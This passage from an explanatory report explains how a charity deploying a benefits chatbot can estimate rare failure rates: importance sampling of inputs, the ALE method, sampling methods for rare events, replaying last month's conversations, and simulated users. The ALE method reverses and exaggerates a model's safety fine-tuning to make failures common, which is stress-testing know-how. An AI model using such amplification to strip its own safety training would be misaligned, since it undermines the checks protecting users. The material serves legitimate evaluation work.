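The tester can also vary the inputs instead of the model. With the cross-entropy method, software tries a wide range of questions, finds which ones the model tends to get wrong, and concentrates the next round on similar questions. It then reweights the results to reflect the original mix of questions. This can save a lot of testing when a small share of inputs causes most of the failures. The inputs must be easy to vary, as with a question that has blanks for a claimant's age, savings and rent, and someone must know the right answer for every combination.

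A newer method makes use of the safety training itself. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after further training meant to suppress a failure. For each possible next token, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities shows how the training changed the model. The researchers reverse that change and exaggerate it:

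log p(token) = log p_before(token) + α × [log p_before(token) − log p_after(token)] + a constant

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Larger values push the model further from its safety training, so the failure becomes more common.

In the researchers' main example, the model has to write a program that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. Neither the original model nor the trained one typically fails even once in 2,000 attempts. With α at 4.5, the altered model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%. The researchers then had to use that rate to estimate the trained model's.

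They assume that the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly linearly with α. They calculate the slope from the failed attempts, by averaging how quickly each one's log-probability rises with α. If the slope were 1.7, for example, the trained model, which is 5.5 steps back from α = 4.5, would have a failure rate of 0.12 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about one in 95,000. A small error in the slope changes this estimate a lot. With a slope of 1.5, it would be three times as high.

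Before anyone labels outputs, the method scans unlabelled ones to find a value of α where the failure is common but the line has not yet started to bend. The researchers also measured failure rates directly, and the lowest were a few per 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. Of the other four, one was five times too high and one was eight times too low. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled outputs, whereas direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands. All the tests used a single model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long conversations.

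Most small deployers can't apply these methods to their logs. ALE needs the full token probabilities from two versions of a model, which a charity renting a closed model cannot obtain. It also needs an exact definition of the failure, so it cannot discover a new kind. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't alter the model. It generates many replies to the same prompt and repeatedly copies the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards a failure. But it uses the model's internal signals to choose which replies to copy, and a log contains only one finished reply to each message. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also uses a model's internal activity, in models far smaller than any commercial chatbot. It reports that some earlier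 methods often estimate the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero because they never find an input that triggers one.

The charity can still use plain repetition for a few critical messages. If staff send one message about suicide 300 times and the crisis line's number appears in every reply, the upper bound on the failure rate for that message is 1%. Software can check for the number, so nobody has to read 300 replies. The result would apply only to that wording.

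### Rerunning recent conversations before a change

Before the charity changes its model or instructions, it can have the new version write the next reply at a random point in each of last month's conversations, as OpenAI did to forecast live failure rates. If new instructions caused many answers to omit the savings limit, the reviewer could see this before any user did.

The old and new versions answer the same messages, so software can compare their replies in all 2,000 conversations and pick out pairs that differ on whether someone qualifies or which conditions apply. The reviewer can spend most of the afternoon on those pairs. Some differences will be due to chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. To estimate how many, staff should run the old version a second time. If its second set of replies contradicts its first in 3% of conversations,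 and the new version's replies contradict that first set in 4%, there is little sign of a real change.

Recent conversations from the charity's own service are the best material. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on older public conversations. They suspect using only the latest traffic would have worked better still. Making the test setup behave like the live service mattered even more, as an exact match would have cut the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The charity should connect the new version to the same search step, filter and guidance pages that users will get.

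A rerun tests only the next reply, because the user's later messages responded to what the old chatbot had said. In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But a charity that has changed how its chatbot asks follow-up questions may need to test a whole conversation.

Simulated users can keep such a conversation going. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nubank, a Brazilian bank, on a chatbot that helps customers with their cards. A language model played customers with different aims and styles, and the simulator invented the results whenever the chatbot looked something up. Across four versions of one chatbot, failure scores in simulated and real conversations were strongly correlated, though four versions are too few to show how reliable the method is. The bank then used simulations to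 choose a replacement model for the chatbot's successor. In a live trial, the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

The charity's simulated users should talk to a chatbot that uses the real search step, because invented search results would hide faults caused by an outdated guidance page. Rerunning old conversations raises a privacy problem that simulation avoids, since a change of supplier would mean sending users' messages to a company they have never dealt with. Staff would first have to remove identifying details and check that the charity's privacy notice allows sharing the messages.

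Neither method is likely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has an 82% chance of not appearing in 2,000 reruns. Last month's log also lacks questions that users have not yet asked, so before benefit rates change in April, staff would need to write some questions about the new rates and add them to the reruns.
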